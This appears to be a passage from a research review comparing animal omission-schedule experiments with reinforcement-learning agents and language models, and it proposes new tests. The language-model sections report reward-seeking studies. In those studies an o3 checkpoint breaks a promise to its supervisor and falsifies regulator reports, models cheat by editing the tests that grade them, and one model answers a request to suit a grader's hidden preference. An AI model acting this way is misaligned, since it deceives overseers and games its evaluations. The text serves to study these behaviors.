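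Reducing randomness too quickly can also make an agent stop trying one of the actions, which leaves it unable to correct its estimate of that action's value. The experimenter should wait for the approach rate to level off after each reduction, then restore the original randomness at the end. The ω = 0.8 agent should return to 62% approach. If an agent's final rate is far from its starting rate, its history during the reduction has probably affected the result.

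### What the architectures predict

The next table gives predicted rates of approach to the original cue after free-reward training. Each agent makes one choice per trial. "S" marks a published simulation result, and "D" marks a prediction derived from the agent's equations or design. The Q-learner, the agent with a built-in approach weight (ω = 0.8), and the cue-bonus agent all have µ = 5 except where random choice is removed. When the cue-bonus agent approaches, it gains 0.5 and loses a reward worth 0.35 after discounting. The default-policy agent is penalized α = 0.1 per unit of departure from its default.

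| Architecture | Omission | Yoked agent | Omission, no random choice | Reversed rule | Harmless second cue added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learner | 0.7% (D) | 50% (D) | 0% (D) | 99% (D) | Avoids the original, indifferent to the new one (D) |
| Built-in approach weight | 62% (S) | 82% (D) | 75% (D) | 99% (D) | Needs an extra rule (D) |
| Feature-value learner, high ω | Loses almost half the rewards (S) | Higher than under omission (D) | Persists (D) | Near 100% (D) | Moves to the new cue (S) |
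| Default-policy agent | Near 0% (D) | Same as its default (D) | 0% (D) | Near 100% (D) | Follows its default between the new cue and refraining (D) |
| Cue-bonus agent | 68% (D) | 92% (D) | 100% (D) | 99% (D) | Depends on which cues pay the bonus (D) |
| Frozen network | Same as after training (D) | Same as after training (D) | 0% or 100%, depending on training (D) | Same as after training (D) | Depends on training (D) |

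Under omission alone, the cue-bonus agent and the agent with a built-in weight are hard to tell apart, with approach rates of 68% and 62%. They differ more when random choice is removed, because the cue-bonus agent then approaches on every trial. Its bonus makes approaching the better choice. A record of all its rewards would show the bonus directly.

The frozen network has an excess approach of zero, like a purely Pavlovian agent, but it is easy to recognize because it behaves the same under the omission rule and the reversed rule. A purely Pavlovian agent that keeps learning would change its behavior, since reward follows the cue more often under the reversed rule.

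The default-policy agent stops approaching in this protocol because free reward never trains it to prefer approach. If the experimenter instead rewards approach for a long time before the omission phase, the agent may keep approaching for a while. A matching group rewarded for staying away should then be slow to start approaching under the reversed rule. Habit would make both groups persist in their trained behavior, whereas attraction to cues would make only the first group persist.

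### Devaluing the reward

A devaluation probe makes the reward worthless after training and tests whether the agent still approaches the cue. Learning has to be off during this test, or the agent could learn from the test trials that the cue no longer leads to anything valuable. For example, *A single reinforcement learning model to unify habit formation and Pavlovian-instrumental interaction* stopped all learning after training, then compared the response rates of agents tested with and without devaluation.

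*Model-based learning protects against forming habits* used a similar method with people, who paid one cent per choice to collect coins. After 200 trials, the experimenters told them that the container for one type of coin was full, so those coins could no longer earn them money. In the 24-trial test with this change, participants never saw the results of their choices, so they had to rely on what they had already learned.

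An ordinary deep agent has no equivalent of being told that the container is full. Its reward is a number used in training, so changing it while learning is off can't affect the agent's behavior. The agent therefore needs an input that shows the reward's current value, and earlier training with different values to learn what that input means.

The experimenter also has to check that the devaluation worked. *The evaluation of devaluation* criticizes experiments in which people eat one food until they are full and then keep responding for it. Participants know they won't have to eat what they earn during the test, and they may be saving it for later or pressing keys out of boredom. In such cases, continued responding doesn't show that the response has become a habit. For an artificial agent, a simple check is to offer the devalued reward beside a small reward of another kind and see which the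 agent takes.

The probe tests whether an agent stores values or recomputes them, which is a different question from whether those values are Pavlovian. If the reward became worth 0 after the omission phase, a Q-learner that relies on stored values would still refrain on more than 99% of trials. A planner that maximizes return would approach on half of trials, because approaching would no longer forfeit anything of value.

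If neither controller takes account of the change, an agent with ω = 0.8 will continue to approach on 62% of trials. If both do, the rate will fall to 50%. If the instrumental controller plans but the cue keeps its stored value, the rate will rise to 82%, because the agent no longer has a reason to refrain but is still attracted to the cue. Such a rise would be strong evidence of a stored attraction to the cue. A drop to 50% wouldn't rule out a Pavlovian channel, since Dayan and colleagues note a debate about whether Pavlovian values respond directly to changes in motivation, without new learning.

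### Removing the suspected module

If an agent has a separate part that seems to cause approach, the most direct test is to switch it off. Approach should then fall to the level expected from random choice.

Lesaint and colleagues predict that if an experimenter disabled the feature learner's counterpart in pigeons, the birds would stop pecking at the keys and the feeder as if these were food, and would no longer distinguish between harmful, harmless and constantly lit keys. They also predict that birds that had favored the key would behave more erratically.

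In the model, some of that erratic behavior would come from the planner, which has only a tenth of the control in a sign-tracker and therefore chooses partly at random. After deleting the feature learner, the experimenter should restore the planner to full strength. Otherwise the remaining random pecks might seem to have another cause.

Which connection the experimenter cuts also matters. Butcher and colleagues mostly studied a system in which one learner predicts a cold wind and sends a simple signal to a second learner, which learns how to respond. Only the link from prediction to signal is fixed, so under an omission rule the second learner could use the same signal to learn when to stay away. After finding a part of a network that predicts reward, the experimenter therefore has to remove its direct influence on the choice of action while leaving the prediction available to the rest of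 the agent.

The navigation agents of Shan and colleagues would suit this test well because researchers can remove the bias toward gates while keeping the points for entering them. A single network trained end to end has no labelled module to remove, so researchers would first have to find units whose suppression reduces approach, then compare the effect with suppressing the same number of randomly chosen units.

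### What researchers have tested so far

Most published omission results for artificial agents come from small simulations that Dayan and colleagues, Lesaint and colleagues, and Burgos built to explain animal behavior. None of these simulations included a yoked agent.

Moskovitz and colleagues came closer to testing a modern agent. They trained recurrent networks, which have a memory of earlier steps, with a standard policy-gradient method. But in the lever task, each network had only five hidden units, pressing had previously earned reward, and the paper didn't report the omission results. In a separate task, where the chances of reward from two actions drifted over time, agents with the default policy tended to repeat earlier choices, while agents without it did not. That supports removing the default policy as a test for habit, although the task had no cue to approach.

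Other studies have parts of what the test needs. Some of Brown and Young's mazes contained a distractor object that had no effect on reward. In an omission version, the distractor would signal a reward that arrives without contact, and touching the distractor would cancel that reward. Brown and Young have released their code and data. Shan and colleagues and Guidi and colleagues both used agents with an explicit Pavlovian bias.

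None of this work tests whether a trained deep reinforcement-learning agent keeps approaching a cue under an omission schedule. Such a test may exist elsewhere, perhaps in experiments that use Animal-AI or Psychlab, two collections of simulated tasks based on animal and human psychology. Until one is available, the predictions for deep networks rest on equations for much simpler agents.

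## Related tests on language models

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train large language models, typically by rewarding a model when its code passes tests or its answer is correct. Two experiments from 2026 tested something close to what the omission schedule tests. One changed what a model believed about its reward, and the other added an irrelevant tag to some training questions to see whether the tag alone would come to trigger an action.

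### Beliefs about what the grader wants

During training, a program called the grader scores a model's outputs. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that follows the developers' wishes behaves just like one that does whatever the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by giving models false beliefs.

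Højmark and colleagues generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, about a world in which the grader gives higher scores to one style of code while users, or OpenAI's leadership, prefer the opposite style. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents described only what each party wanted, never how a model behaved, so the copies had no behavior to imitate. If each copy then tended to write code in the style that the grader preferred in its training documents, they called the model reward-seeking.

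The documents had to describe two parties who wanted different things, because in early trials with documents about only one party, models inferred that the other parties wanted the same thing. A change in style therefore didn't show whom the model was trying to please.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints, copies of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a single training run. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided with the grader more than early ones did, whichever party opposed it. Their choices in conflicts between the other parties, such as users and leadership, changed much less.

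In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could finish its task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise. The last row is calculated from the percentages.

| What the documents taught | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |
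| Difference in log-odds | 0.7 | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it was given any documents. Most of the difference therefore comes from the copy that learned the grader rewards honesty and largely stopped breaking promises. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, showed a similar pattern.

The method also identified models known to chase reward. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained two models that learned to cheat by editing the tests that graded their code. In one, based on the open model gpt-oss-120b, the average shift toward the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original model. In the other, based on Kimi K2.5, the shift was 15 points, compared with 2 in the original.

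The o3 result comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and training on the documents may have changed the models in unintended ways. Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to make the documents work, so they warn that a negative result on a new model could reflect a poor setup. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) compared published versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning but did not replicate the o3 result. The failed replication is hard to interpret because the trend in o3 may not be general, or the documents may have worked less well on Olmo.

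A reward-seeker in this sense acts on its beliefs about the grader, which may be wrong, so it differs from a return maximizer such as a Q-learner, which doesn't represent a grader. If a reward-seeker believed that approaching a cue would cancel its reward, it should hold back. The late o3 checkpoint therefore looks less like a pigeon that keeps pecking under omission than the early one does. But neither checkpoint lost any reward for its choices during the test, and neither was still learning from reward. The experiment measured whose preferences a model serves when it believes those preferences conflict, which leaves open whether cues that predict reward attract the model.

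### Tags that trigger a search

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied cues directly by training a fairly small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to answer questions using a web search tool and a Python interpreter. Half of the 1,000 training questions were factual and benefited from a search. The other half were math problems, for which Python was more useful. In the main runs, every factual question carried the same tag, such as a line that looked like a reference to a web index. The tag did not affect whether a search would help.

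The trained model then received math problems with and without the tag. The web-index tag raised its search rate from 0.9% to 40.1% on school-level problems, and from 2.7% to 22.6% on harder ones. The same tag hardly changed the search rate of a model trained on the same questions without tags, so the effect came from the pairing during training.

Pairing a tag with a tool was not enough to make the model call that tool, however. The tags on the math problems, which suggested Python, led to few extra Python calls on factual questions. The model had barely improved at math during training, while its accuracy on factual questions had risen from about 45% to 75%. Yang and colleagues suggest that a cue becomes associated with a tool only once the agent has learned to use that tool well.

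The meaning of the tag mattered too. A tag resembling a Python notebook header was attached to the factual questions and accompanied searching as reliably as the web-index tag did, but it raised the search rate on math problems by at most 3.5 points. If a cue's effect depended only on what it predicted, the two tags should have worked about equally well. The difference must come from what the model had learned about such text before this training.

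Yang and colleagues also used a tag that told the model how to format its answer, and they varied how reliably the tag appeared with factual questions.

| Tagged training questions that were factual | Extra searches on harder math, in points | Extra searches on school-level math, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
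| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

They interpret the drop between 80% and 70% as a threshold below which reinforcement learning doesn't amplify the correlation. One plausible reason for the drop is that the less reliable tag also appeared on more math problems, so the model trained on more cases where the tag was present but no search was needed. But this wouldn't explain why the drop is so sudden. Each row comes from a single training run of 30 steps, so the threshold might lie elsewhere in another run.

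The comparison with the pigeons depends on whether the cued search ever reduced the model's reward while it was learning. In the main runs, it probably didn't. The tag appeared only on questions where searching tended to help, and the reward depended only on the final answer, so a needless search was not itself penalized. The model met tagged math problems only in the test, after it had stopped learning. The result is therefore similar to that of the agents in Langosco and colleagues' coin game, which had also stopped learning and kept running to where the coin used to be.

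The needless searches may have caused some wrong answers in the test. The model solved fewer math problems when any one of the three search-related tags was present. The largest drop was 11.8 points, for the formatting tag on school-level problems. Searches can't explain all of that drop, because the model searched on only 9.5% of those problems.

Under an omission schedule, the cued action cancels the reward every time. The 80% and 90% runs come slightly closer to this because some tagged training questions were math problems. If a search led to a wrong answer on one of these, the model lost reward and could learn from the loss. The shortcut survived in these runs, but searching still helped on most tagged questions, and Yang and colleagues didn't measure how often it led to a loss.

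In another set of runs, the agent lost 0.5 for every tool call that a second language model judged unnecessary. A correct answer was worth 1, so two such calls cancelled it out. With this penalty, the search rate on math problems was at most 0.3%, with or without the tag, and the agent's accuracy did not fall.

This suggests that the shortcut is easy to prevent when needless actions reduce reward, as expected of an agent that learns from consequences. However, the penalty applied from the start of training, so it prevented the habit instead of breaking an established one. The agent also never saw a tagged math problem in training, so it can't have learned from experience that searching on one lowered its reward. It must have generalized from other questions, perhaps by becoming more reluctant to search at all. Yang and colleagues report search rates under the penalty only for math problems,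 where never searching would look the same as searching only when necessary.

The extra searches are better explained as an action strengthened by reward than as a Pavlovian response, because the model had been rewarded for searching when the tag was present. The Williamses' ten untrained pigeons, by contrast, had never earned grain by pecking the key.

### Why varied training may favor reward-seeking

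In these two experiments, o3 adapted to what it believed would earn reward, while the smaller model followed an irrelevant tag. Differences in how varied their training was might explain part of this contrast. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

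Training on more varied environments may favor reward-seeking over habits that each work in only one environment, because reward-seeking can be reinforced in all of them. Suppose training consists of 1,000 updates spread evenly over 10 environments. Each local habit gets 100 chances to grow stronger, while the strategy of working out what is rewarded and doing that gets 1,000. With 100 environments, each local habit gets only 10 chances, and the general strategy still gets 1,000. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis with a toy model, in which reward-seeking comes to dominate if there is enough variety, even if it is very rare at the start.

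If the prediction is right, a model trained on a few kinds of task should be more likely to keep following a cue under an omission rule than one trained on many. The experiments on o3 and Qwen can't test this because the models also differed in size and training time, and the researchers measured different things. A proper test would give copies of one model equal amounts of training, some on a few kinds of task and others on many, and then put them all under the same omission rule.

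### An omission test for a language-model agent

Researchers could test a language-model agent on an omission schedule by having it work in a folder of files. On some trials, a file with an arbitrary name appears, and the agent receives a reward of 1 at the end of the trial unless it opens the file, which counts as approaching the cue. The file contains nothing useful, and trials without it give no reward. The file's name should vary between copies of the agent, because Yang and colleagues found that a cue's meaning affects its power.

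The usual free-reward phase may not teach such an agent anything. Yang and colleagues trained their model with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method in which the model attempts the same prompt several times and the attempts that score above the group's average are reinforced. If the file is part of the prompt and the reward is free, every attempt scores 1, so none is above average. GRPO also doesn't separately estimate how valuable a situation is, so it has no equivalent of v, the cue's value in Dayan and colleagues' equation. If the agent opens the file after this phase, its tendency to do so must come from earlier training.

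In policy-gradient methods that train a value network, the network would learn that the file predicts reward, but these methods use its estimates to evaluate the agent's actions, not to choose them. An attraction to the file would therefore have to develop inside the model, for example because the value network and the policy share most of their connections. This makes the design a more interesting test of whether a Pavlovian-like influence can arise without a designer adding it.

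The agent also has to leave the file alone often enough to learn that this earns reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks traits during reinforcement learning with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. In the equation's simplest form, a trait becomes more or less common in proportion to its covariance with reward. A trait can therefore spread without being rewarded itself if it tends to occur in successful attempts, but a trait that never appears can't become more common.

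An agent that opens the file nearly every time is therefore under little pressure to stop, and with GRPO it can be under none for long stretches. Yang and colleagues used eight attempts per prompt and 64 prompts per training step. If an agent trained with their settings opened the file 99.9% of the time, only 0.8% of its eight-attempt groups would include an attempt that didn't open it, and about three in five training steps would include no such attempt. Many language-model agents open files by default, so the experimenter should measure how often the agent opens this one before the omission phase and, if it nearly always does, force it to leave the file unopened on some trials.

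**A yoked copy.** Reinforcement learning can change a language model even when the rewards are random. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* describes an experiment in which such rewards raised a math model's score on a standard test by 15.8 points, compared with 24.6 for rewards based on correct answers. Other popular open models, such as Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, did not show this pattern. An agent might likewise start or stop opening the file for reasons unrelated to the reward it loses, and a yoked copy would reveal such a change.

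A language model, unlike a pigeon, may read the omission rule in its prompt and comply on the first trial. That would show that it can follow an instruction or reason about consequences, but it would have learned nothing from reward. Its choice on the first trial, before it has lost any reward, therefore has to be analyzed separately from later choices.

Telling a model the reward rule can also distort the result. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked a late o3 checkpoint for a random odd number, while a stray block of text in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model answered 4. In other cases, models took a stated grader preference to be a trap and did the opposite of what the grader rewarded. An agent that reads "opening this file cancels your reward" might leave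 the file alone to earn the reward, or because it suspects a test.

The experiment therefore needs at least three groups. One reads the rule in the prompt, one learns it from synthetic documents like those of Højmark and colleagues, and one can discover it only by losing rewards. If agents in the last group see the results of earlier trials, they may work out the rule by reasoning, without any change to their weights. Hiding those results would force them to learn through weight updates alone, but learning would take many more trials.

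Persistent opening would be most informative in an agent that can state the rule and has often been rewarded for leaving the file alone, yet still opens it more often than a neutral file. Such an agent would resemble the people in Failing and colleagues' experiment, who looked at the distractor despite the warning, most clearly in their fastest eye movements. An experimenter could look for a similar pattern by comparing trials where the agent reasons at length before acting with trials where it must act immediately.
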